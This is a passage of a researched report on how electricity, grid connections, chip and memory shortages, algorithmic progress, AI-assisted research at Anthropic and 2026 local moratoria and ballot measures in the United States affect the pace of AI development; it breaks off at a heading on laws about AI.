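A country with plenty of electricity can still have too little in the districts where companies want to build. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use language models to read company reports, policy documents and news, and to estimate where six large companies will build. They divide each region's expected data centre demand in 2030 by its generating capacity, and treat a result above 0.25 as a sign that it may need new lines or extra supply at peak times.

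Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes how several of the same places have handled the pressure.

| Place | Stress index, 2030 | Grid and demand | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Below 0.10 | About a three-year wait in the east; 33 GW of new data centre demand forecast by 2031 | Runs its own grid |
| Virginia | 0.20–0.30 | Five- to seven-year wait in the north; state demand could double in ten years | Sales tax exemption |
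| Ireland | Nearly 0.5 | Data centres' share of electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024 | New sites must provide generation or storage to match their demand, and add renewable supply |
| West London | Not estimated | Some housing developers were warned in 2022 of waits until 2037 | First come, first served |

The index is a rough guide. It measures how concentrated data centres are, so it can miss a region with plenty of power plants but too few power lines. It may also be too low for Texas, because the state's grid operator forecast in 2025 that AI and cryptocurrency mining would need 33 GW, which equals 36% of the grid's record demand.

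Texas has more of the large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks than any other state, about twice as many as Virginia. Quick grid connections may explain this, but so may Texas's cheap gas, strong sunshine and plentiful land. Virginia became the world's largest data centre cluster despite long waits for grid connections, and data centres more than quadrupled their share of Ireland's electricity before the regulator introduced its present connection rules in 2025. In West London, data centres were only one cause of the shortage of grid capacity. These comparisons suggest that grid conditions and rules influence where companies build, but provide little evidence about how much they build in total.

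Local power limits will delay AI less if companies can easily build elsewhere. Qu and colleagues modelled this for 149 countries, including over 240,000 high-voltage lines as well as gas pipelines and fibre-optic cables. They projected that if countries rely on expanding their local energy systems, 10–15% of the world's data centres will still be waiting for a connection in 2030. Building those data centres where power is plentiful, such as in Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula, could bring more than 95% of the delayed capacity online.

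That is probably too optimistic about how freely companies can move. Governments restrict exports of advanced chips, and some customers need their data to stay in the country. American builders also haven't gone very far in search of power yet. According to Kauf, 19 of the 21 large AI data centres they were working on in mid-2026 were within about 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

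### How much electricity could delay AI by 2030

The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that grid limits could delay about 20% of the data centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030. The estimate is based on where companies planned to build, how congested the local grids were and how long connections took. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, judges that energy will probably not stop AI developers from scaling up their computing this decade.

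These judgements are compatible because they concern different things. The IEA estimate covers all kinds of data centres, and it concerns delays rather than cancellations. The safety report is mainly about the largest training runs, which it projects will need 4–16 GW in 2030. It estimates that American construction can probably support runs of about 10 GW, with companies linking data centres in different regions. A single leading developer can also outbid others for scarce power. But the top of the report's 4–16 GW range is well above 10 GW, so electricity could still limit the very largest runs.

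If the world's AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a 20% shortfall in 2030 would set it back by only about three months. If AI data centres had a larger shortfall than others and lacked 40% of their capacity, the setback would be nearly seven months. If the IEA's estimate is right, these figures are a rough upper limit on how much better grid policy could bring computing forward by then.

Forecasters disagree about how much power AI will need. The IEA expects data centres' electricity use to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, when the average draw would be about 108 GW. Ostrovsky extends the recent trend and finds that AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 GW by then. If they used 60–80% of that on average, as data centres typically do, their consumption would equal more than half of the IEA's forecast for all data centres worldwide.

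Part of the gap comes from method. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* explains that the IEA's method starts from shipments of computing equipment, while the American research institute EPRI starts from data centres that companies are building or have announced and estimates how many they will finish. Unlike a trend line, the IEA's forecast also allows for bottlenecks. Its figure for 2030 has barely changed since 2025, even though the IEA expected the largest technology companies to raise their investment by 75% in 2026. The agency says that shortages of energy equipment and chips have made faster growth less likely. If the agency is right, physical limits, including electricity, will keep AI from following its recent trend.

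### Other shortages

More power adds working data centres only until another input, such as chips, runs short. Suppose manufacturers can supply enough chips in a year to fill 10 GW of data centres, but grids and on-site plants can power only 8 GW. A reform that provides another 4 GW would add only 2 GW of working data centres.

Memory is now a serious limit on the buildout. The IEA reports that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory emerged around the start of 2026 and should last until at least the end of 2027. Transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers also have backlogs of several years, and a data centre may need them even if its grid operator approves the connection immediately.

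Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald links to late deliveries of data centre capacity. It can be hard to tell which limit causes such delays. The suppliers might have been waiting for power, equipment or builders, and faster grid connections would have helped only if they were waiting for power.

### What would have happened without government help

The American spending boom began before the federal policies meant to encourage it. The five largest spenders raised their capital expenditure by 51% in 2024, before either Biden's or Trump's order on data centres. Their spending grew even faster in 2025 and 2026, but the timing alone doesn't show that the orders were responsible, because by then companies had also signed large contracts with AI developers and cloud revenue was growing quickly.

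The federal reform of grid connections cannot have sped up AI development much yet, because the new rules are not in force. Allsup (2026), in *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for*, reported at the end of November that developers faced a more fractured set of rules than ever.

The strongest argument that government help could matter is that private investors may build too few power plants. Crosier and colleagues model the Texas electricity market, where prices rise until demand matches supply. A company that adds a plant lowers the price it gets for power from its existing ones. Suppose it owns 10 GW of plants and sells power at $60 per megawatt-hour. If adding 1 GW lowers the price to $54, its revenue falls by 1%, before it pays for the new plant. Investors may also hold back because plants are slow to build and the forecast demand may never appear.

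There is some sign of this at PJM, the grid operator that serves Virginia. Its forecast of demand for 2028–29 rose by about 2,000 megawatts, but its July 2026 auction for that period attracted only about 525 megawatts of new supply. Loans and guaranteed prices could help close such a gap, as could long-term contracts between technology companies and new suppliers that have no existing plants to protect.

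The same model suggests that extra power plants might do more for other customers than for AI. With no new supply, the price rises from $30 to $60 in ten years. At $60, data centres still buy 56% of the power they would have bought at $30, while everyone else buys only 25%. Crosier and colleagues assumed these responses, and the second is implausibly strong. Still, data centre owners can afford to pay more because electricity is a small part of their costs. New plants would mainly keep household and factory bills down where data centres can outbid other users. But a higher bid may not get a data centre connected sooner if it is waiting for a line or a substation.

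Researchers could isolate a policy's effect by comparing similar projects before and after a rule changed, in places that adopted it and places that didn't. The FERC reforms may allow this if grid operators introduce them at different times. Researchers would also need to track companies across state borders, since most of the investment that Virginia's tax exemption attracted may otherwise have gone to other states.

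Financial models are another way to estimate a policy's effects. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* uses a model of construction costs, revenues, taxes and project length to show how governments can change companies' decisions. Such a model can show that a tax break makes a site more profitable, but the developer may still have to wait for electrical transformers.

Government policy can also slow the buildout. Crosier and colleagues call renewable energy the fastest way to add capacity, but say that permitting problems and political and local opposition can delay projects for years. In the model by Newkirk and colleagues, solar power with batteries is ready two years before a new gas plant, yet Trump's permitting order covers gas equipment and excludes solar.

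## Whether more computing power makes AI improve faster

By 2030, electricity shortages could have delayed the growth of the world's AI computing power by a few months. How much that would slow AI progress depends on how much of the progress comes from computing power. For years, more computing power reliably made models better, but better methods have also contributed a great deal, and AI now seems to be speeding up the research that produces them.

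### Scaling laws

In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Researchers measure its errors with a number called the loss, and a lower loss is better. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they fitted a formula to the results:

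loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. The 1.69 represents errors that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model gets bigger or trains on more text. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* calculations, so increasing either one requires more compute.

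DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its loss under the formula is about 1.94, of which 0.25 is avoidable. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would need 100 times the compute and have a loss of about 1.81. So a hundredfold increase in compute halves the avoidable loss. Perplexity, the measure OpenAI's leaders proposed for limiting AI, would fall from 6.9 to 6.1.

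Researchers at Epoch AI later corrected the numbers in the formula, but its general shape has held up well. It gave companies an unusually good reason to buy chips, because they could estimate a bigger model's gains before paying for it. It also meant they had to keep multiplying their compute to make steady progress. But the formula predicts only a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text. It doesn't predict how low the loss must be before a model can prove a theorem or write reliable software.

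### What reasoning models changed

Bengio and colleagues report that developers now get more of their improvements after this first stage of training, although scaling up that stage still helps. Developers rely more on reinforcement learning and let models reason at length before answering, which uses more compute for each question.

Epoch AI compared these reasoning models with earlier ones on four measures of ability. On three of them, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast. Epoch AI found no sign of acceleration on the fourth, an index based on the WeirdML V2 test. Developers introduced longer reasoning and heavier reinforcement learning within the same few months, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

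Neither technique removes the need for chips. If a model writes ten times as many tokens before each answer, its owner needs roughly ten times as much compute to serve the same requests. Reinforcement learning at first used little compute compared with the rest of training, so developers could expand it enormously without buying much new hardware. They can't repeat that once it makes up a large share of the compute used for training.

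### Growth accounting

Researchers often combine compute and better methods into a single quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method achieves the same result with a third of the compute, each chip can do as much as three did before. Gains in efficiency multiply with growth in physical compute, so if physical compute grows 3.3-fold in a year and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows about tenfold.

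If companies stopped increasing the number of chips and only replaced old ones with better ones, physical compute would grow only roughly 1.6-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in the leading AI supercomputers grew about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, while the performance of each chip also rose 1.6-fold a year. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow a thousandfold.

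| Scenario | Physical compute, yearly growth | Methods, yearly growth | Effective compute, yearly growth | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast buildout | 3.3-fold | 3-fold | 9.9-fold | 3.0 years |
| Slower compute, methods unaffected | 1.6-fold | 3-fold | 4.8-fold | 4.4 years |
| Slower compute, methods slow in proportion | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 7.7 years |

The times depend on the natural logarithms of the growth factors, which are 2.29 for 9.9 and 1.57 for 4.8. The slower buildout therefore reduces the growth rate by about a third if methods keep improving at the same speed. But researchers need compute to test new methods, so a slower buildout may also slow progress on methods. In the last row, it slows methods as much as hardware, and the growth rate falls by about 60%.

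The same arithmetic applies to electricity. If a 20% shortfall in 2030 delayed physical compute by three months, effective compute would be delayed by only about 1.3 months as long as methods kept improving threefold a year. The better methods would help close the gap. If the shortage also slowed research on methods, the delay could be up to three months.

### Where better methods come from

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the usual estimate that methods become about three times more compute-efficient each year. It analysed over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). Growth in physical compute contributed even more to progress over the period than better methods did.

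In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible for the improvement. Based on the earlier work, they put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold. They removed important innovations from small models to measure how much each had helped, but this explained less than a tenfold gain. Other published results explained less than another tenfold, leaving most of the improvement unexplained.

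Gundlach and colleagues found much of the rest of the gain by comparing two designs at different scales. Transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, needed less compute than an older design called the LSTM, and their advantage grew as the models got larger. With this effect included, the researchers could explain a 6,930-fold gain, mostly from the switch to transformers.

Suppose a new design needs half as much compute as the old one for a small model, and its advantage doubles with every hundredfold increase in scale. For a model 10,000 times as large, it needs an eighth as much. The same design is then a twofold improvement for a researcher with a small computer and an eightfold improvement for a company with a huge one. Some of the progress that growth accounting attributes to better methods therefore depends on companies having bought enough chips to benefit from those methods.

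This is good evidence that the two factors are harder to separate than the formula suggests. It is weaker evidence about 2026 methods, because most of the gain came from one 2017 invention and the researchers had to extrapolate from small experiments.

### A forecast with slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how the length of tasks that AI can complete would change if companies added compute more slowly. They measured a task's length by how long it takes a person, and counted AI as able to complete a task if it succeeded half the time.

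Their argument starts from two assumptions. The length of these tasks depends on effective compute, and researchers improve methods by running experiments, although new ideas get harder to find. Both compute and task length grew at fairly steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues show that, under these assumptions, the growth rates must be proportional:

future growth in task length = future compute growth × (past growth in task length ÷ past compute growth)

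If the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves, the logarithmic growth rate of task length also halves. Adding human researchers to the model reduces this slowdown only slightly, from 50% to about 45%.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family vary in size but use nearly the same methods, so differences in their performance mostly reflect compute. With ten times the training compute, models could complete tasks about 2.8 times as long, and this relationship was reasonably steady over about four orders of magnitude. The gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models, and they don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

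They then used OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033, four years later than if the old trend continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If larger models bring shrinking gains, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

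Progress has since been much faster than the model assumed. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for task length at about 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, while the forecast used the older figure of seven months. If task length and compute had to grow in proportion, compute would also have had to double twice as often, growing 16-fold a year instead of 4-fold, for example. But OpenAI's reported compute, measured in gigawatts, only about tripled in 2025. Better training for reasoning probably explains some of the difference.

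The forecast's dates therefore look too late, though a slowdown in compute could still delay progress substantially. The forecast also leaves out the possibility that AI will do so much research that experiments stop being the main limit, and this omission matters more now than it did in 2025.

### Anthropic's faster progress

According to Bot Mutiny, METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

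AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it concerns scores on well-specified tasks, which may not reflect messier work. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on more and more of these tests, so further improvement is harder to measure.

METR guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but other factors probably had more influence in late 2025. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers see "signs of life". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed an early warning threshold.

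In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up might be a delayed effect of reasoning training rather than a result of coding agents. The blogger points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning training, while Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company had one speed-up of similar size, and OpenAI's happened without coding agents.

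METR's figure drops to 1.4 when it includes all developers. This fits the explanation fairly well, because a company that is catching up will speed up more than the industry as a whole. METR offers two other explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers a related objection, that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and then continued at the old pace. The released models alone are compatible with this, but the unreleased ones are not. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. That is good evidence of a lasting change, but a weaker answer to nostalgebraist, who also expects a lasting speed-up from reasoning training. METR may have seen evidence that settles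 the question, but Anthropic redacted its reasons for crediting AI.

### How much of the speed-up depends on data centres

Increasing training compute can still contribute to progress, even though METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Suppose that more compute and better methods each used to add one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units a year while compute still adds one, methods must now be adding three. If the company then stopped increasing its training compute, progress would fall to three units a year, even if its research on methods continued at full speed.

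Cotra (2026) uses similar accounting in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. To double overall progress, methods would have to improve about two to three times as fast. If experiments and researchers' work matter equally, and the supply of compute for experiments follows its previous trend, progress on methods rises with the square root of the work, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times.

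Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's figure. Their reports support that figure only modestly, because people can badly misjudge their own speed, as the programmers in METR's early 2025 experiment did.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption about experiments. When AI lets researchers test more ideas, their company has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test them on. Extra compute for experiments could therefore be part of the cause, which METR's finding about training compute does not rule out. Tadepalli's main calculation uses this formula:

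progress on methods = research labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplies labour by ten and Anthropic also gives researchers ten times the compute, labour accounts for 55% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. Splitting the 80% that METR attributes to AI in the same proportion gives 44% for AI's own work and 36% for the added compute.

But Anthropic would have had to give its researchers ten times as much compute as they would have received anyway. That seems too much for one year, when the world's total AI compute was growing only about threefold and the company was already paying extra for short-term capacity. With three times as much, compute would explain about 28% of the improvement, and AI's own share of the acceleration would be about 58%. Another reason to expect less than a tenfold increase is that additional compute gets more expensive as a company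 takes it away from customers.

Anthropic could largely settle this by publishing how much compute its researchers used before and during the acceleration. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic has since begun reporting on its use of compute, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says outside evaluators will monitor such figures.

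AI assistants need chips too, so a company that runs thousands of coding agents has to give them compute it could have used for training or sold to customers. But a better model can help a researcher get more done in the same time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is better evidence than staff estimates, though it comes from a single task and compares two AI models rather than work with and without AI.

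### Whether compute will hold back automated research

If AI eventually does nearly all the work of AI researchers, companies could have far more research labour. But they would still need compute for experiments, and they can't copy chips the way they copy software. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input, such as labour, can replace another, such as compute. The next table assumes that labour and compute start equally important and that compute then stays fixed.

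| Elasticity | Research speed with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace compute) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 (easy to replace compute) | 4.3 times | 30 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the speed of research. With an elasticity of 2, there is no limit.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, using data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If a company uses more researchers per unit of compute when researchers become relatively cheaper, the two can probably replace each other. Their main estimate was about 2.6, which suggests that researchers can easily replace compute.

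They then took into account that a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the best current models. Those models keep growing, so a company can own more compute every year and still run only a few such experiments. This version gave an elasticity of about zero, which would make compute a hard limit. With only four companies and two such different estimates, the data can't settle the dispute.

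The answer may depend largely on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues' results partly support the second estimate, because researchers working only at a small scale would have underestimated the transformer. But their method partly supports the first. They found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale by testing small models of several sizes and extending the trend, which is much cheaper than training the largest models.

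Even with an elasticity of 1, a lack of compute might stop AI research from speeding itself up indefinitely. Whitfill and colleagues cite rough estimates for OpenAI under which doubling both labour and experimental compute eventually makes methods about 1.9 times as efficient. Labour accounts for about two thirds of the effect, so doubling labour alone makes methods only 1.55 times as efficient. If this let the company run 1.55 times as many AI researchers on the same chips, they would produce another 1.3-fold improvement, followed by a smaller one. Progress would speed up at first, then slow down unless the company kept adding compute.

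In that calculation, better AI only adds labour, but smarter AI might also choose better experiments. Davidson (2025) argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that automated researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and concentrate on approaches that need less compute. He also doubts that estimates from ordinary industries, where workers and machines often can't replace each other, apply to research with abundant and very capable AI.

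If AI chose experiments so well that a company needed only half the compute to learn the same things, the effect would be like doubling the number of chips it had for experiments. Under Tadepalli's formula, this would make progress on methods about 37% faster. The gain would be smaller if research on the largest models still needed large experiments.

Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of compute is about to stop automated research. But Anthropic is still adding compute quickly, so we can't infer from METR's finding what would happen if the supply stopped growing. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

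Forecasters have tended to expect slower progress. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), AI experts gave a median estimate of 20.5% for the chance that progress would become three times as fast, even if AI could beat human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) gave a median of 18%. Both groups thought a large acceleration in the growth of physical compute was unlikely, and expected improvements after initial training to be the most likely to speed up.

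Anthropic's acceleration also surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate of around twice the earlier pace was closer to what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying.

These misses are a reason to be wary of confident predictions that progress will soon stall, including those based on a shortage of compute. But AI companies' revenue was growing very quickly over the same period and, as Todd points out, more revenue means more money for compute, so the misses aren't evidence that compute matters little.

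The dispute over compute also affects how much new data centres are worth. If experiments are the main limit, each additional chip becomes more valuable as AI researchers get cheaper, and delays in supplying power would hold back AI more than they do now. If AI can find better methods with few experiments, progress could keep speeding up in existing data centres.

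## Votes, surveys and laws that slow the buildout

Many American voters and some governments want fewer data centres or stricter terms for building them. In 2026 hundreds of towns and counties paused construction, and New York, Texas and Oregon stopped issuing some of the permits that data centres need. Members of Congress have proposed laws that could slow AI development directly. So far these efforts have delayed only a small part of the data centres that companies are building, but they could delay more of those planned to open in 2028.

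### The ballot measures of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres. CNBC counted 41, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and Fortune counted 45, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, listed 47 by November 29, according to Hunter's *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (2026). Of those 47, voters approved 33 of the 34 that would restrict data centres and rejected all 13 that favoured development, for example by advising officials to approve projects. Those 13 won an average of 20.2% of the vote.

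Ohio had 21 of the measures in CNBC's count. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio communities that banned data centres outright and four that banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Even the 25-megawatt limit rules out any large AI site. Meta's Prometheus, also in Ohio, has 27 times that much IT power.

Some measures still allow developers to build. Voters in Perry, Ohio, will require financial guarantees from companies that want tax incentives. Janesville, Wisconsin, will hold a vote on any project worth more than $450 million at a former General Motors site. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs at least 60 times that much, so even a small AI project there would probably need voters' approval.

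Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, was the exception. Voters there rejected a restriction by 325 to 105. The measure would have required an independent technical review and a public hearing before the city approved a large development (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). It would not have affected the data centre that Applied Digital is already building there. The mayor, who opposed the measure, says the result should not be treated as a simple referendum on data centres, and the measure's supporters blame its defeat on a campaign against it (Minot Daily News, 2026, *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*). The vote is therefore weak evidence that people in Harwood want more data centres.

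The towns that voted are not a fair sample of the country, because measures are more likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. Surveys are a better guide, and they also show opposition. Hunter cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71% of US adults opposed building AI data centres in their local area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction, as Trapnell reports.

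### Local objections and the pace of AI

Opponents in Gallup's survey most often mentioned data centres' use of water and energy, followed by quality of life, higher electricity bills and pollution, particularly noise. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also describes anger over utility costs and pollution, while *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds land use and local control. Air pollution has become a bigger issue as more developers burn gas on site.

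Almost none of these complaints is about AI. A family worried about its water supply would oppose a bottling plant for the same reason, and might use ChatGPT every day. A developer can often address such complaints by paying for grid upgrades or changing the cooling system, and then build the same amount of computing capacity.

Other surveys have covered the pace of AI development itself. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed more than 3,000 US adults. Asked to choose, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Around the start of October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults. In that survey, 64% thought either that nobody should build superhuman AI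 until scientists had shown it to be safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it, while 5% supported fast development with little regulation.

These are large majorities, but the questions probably make the preference for slower AI look firmer than it is. Safety rules are easy to support when a survey attaches no other drawback to them, and the institute had an interest in the answer it got. Even if the true figures were 20 points lower, supporters of maximum speed would still be a small minority.

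### Moratoria and state freezes

A moratorium is a temporary stop on approvals, usually to give officials time to write rules. Hunter reports that by early November 2026, researchers at the Digital Infrastructure Governance & Society lab, affiliated with the University of Virginia, had reviewed more than 300 local moratoria in force across 45 states. By their count, local governments passed 73 in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, but only 28 in September, so the pace of new moratoria may have peaked.

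*Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reported a similar total at the end of June, before much of that summer wave. But its count goes back to 2023 and includes permanent bans, so it can't be used to work out how fast the number is growing.

The most common length of the 126 moratoria in the lab's database is one year, and local governments have extended at least 25 of them. Several California cities began with 45-day emergency measures and then added months or years. Many places, including Superior and Oshkosh in Wisconsin, adopted moratoria when no project had been proposed. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes this as a new phase, in which developers face uncertain rules even where they have proposed nothing.

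The federal government can't do much about local bans. Hunter notes that Trump signed a law on December 3 to streamline federal permits, but data centres typically don't need them. In August Trump wrote that communities opposing data centres would "end up being backwards and poor".

State governments have more power than towns because a developer can't escape state rules by moving to the next county. Three states have used this power.

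| State | What it stopped | When |
|---|---|---|
| New York | State environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres | From July 14, 2026, for up to a year |
| Texas | Approval of grid connections for data centres, during an audit | From August 2026; grid operator aimed to report by December 10 |
| Texas | Environmental permits for data centre projects | September 21 to mid-November 2026 |
| Oregon | Air and water-discharge permits, after an earlier freeze on state land | October 9, 2026, to July 1, 2027 |

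New York was the first state to impose a moratorium on new large data centers. The legislature had passed a bill for a one-year pause, but Governor Kathy Hochul acted on her own, according to Hughes (2026), in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*. In a statement carried by WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, Hochul said the state would use the time to write rules that protect electricity customers and the environment. The moratorium halted $10 billion of development, according to the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). If that figure includes the chips, it would pay for roughly a third of a gigawatt of AI computing.

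Texas matters much more because companies are building so many data centres there. Governor Greg Abbott first paused grid connections, according to the Associated Press' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Developers could still generate their own power until September 21, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits too, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Gov. Greg Abbott broadens moratorium on data center approvals* (2026).

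Abbott's moratorium on data center permits did not stop all permitting, and it was short. Two campaign groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after he ordered it, according to Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*. Texas regulators were reviewing permits again by November 17, about eight weeks after the order, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

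By then Abbott had lost his bid for re-election (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). The winner, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). She takes office in January 2027, so Texas may freeze permits again.

### How much planned capacity the restrictions affect

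The most detailed estimates come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry to investors. Its analysts check projects one by one. A moratorium delays a project only if it covers the project's site, stops an approval the project still needs, and lasts beyond the date when the developer needs that approval.

Suppose a county stops rezoning land for 12 months. This doesn't delay a developer who already has the zoning and needs only a building permit, or one who won't need rezoning for another 18 months. A developer who needs rezoning in month four has to wait eight months.

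In September the firm estimated that local restrictions covered roughly 20 gigawatts of planned capacity, but that only 1.5 gigawatts faced delay (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*). By mid-October about 2.3 gigawatts out of 21 faced delay, all in three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The October figure excludes the freeze on environmental permits in Texas. The firm expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027, so the delayed projects equal about 6% of a year's construction, or three weeks' worth.

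Data Center Watch's first report sounds more dramatic than some other counts because it added up the announced value of projects that had met local opposition. It found that $18 billion of projects were blocked and another $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. The delayed total includes a project's full announced value whether it lost two months or three years.

*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) disputes the popular claim that half of that year's American data centre capacity would be late or cancelled, and traces the claim to a Bloomberg article about electrical parts from China. Even if the claim had been right, it would have revealed little about the effect of local opposition.

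No public count shows how many blocked projects reappear elsewhere. Developers have room to move, since the United States has more than 3,000 counties, and even if each of the 300 moratoria covered a whole county, about nine tenths of counties would have none. But the best sites have strong power lines and cheap land, and a developer who leaves one may have to start again in another grid operator's queue, so many projects that move will be late. A project that leaves Texas would lose more than one that moves to a neighbouring county, because Texas also offers cheap gas and relatively short waits for grid power.

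Conditions are less of an obstacle than pauses, because a company that loses hundreds of millions of dollars for every month a finished site stands idle can afford quite expensive conditions. Barkin and colleagues looked at 20 candidates for governor in ten states with a lot of planned data centre capacity. Nine wanted a pause on new construction, and the other 11 wanted developers to meet conditions such as studying their water use or paying for infrastructure. The split was about even by party.

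### Laws on AI itself

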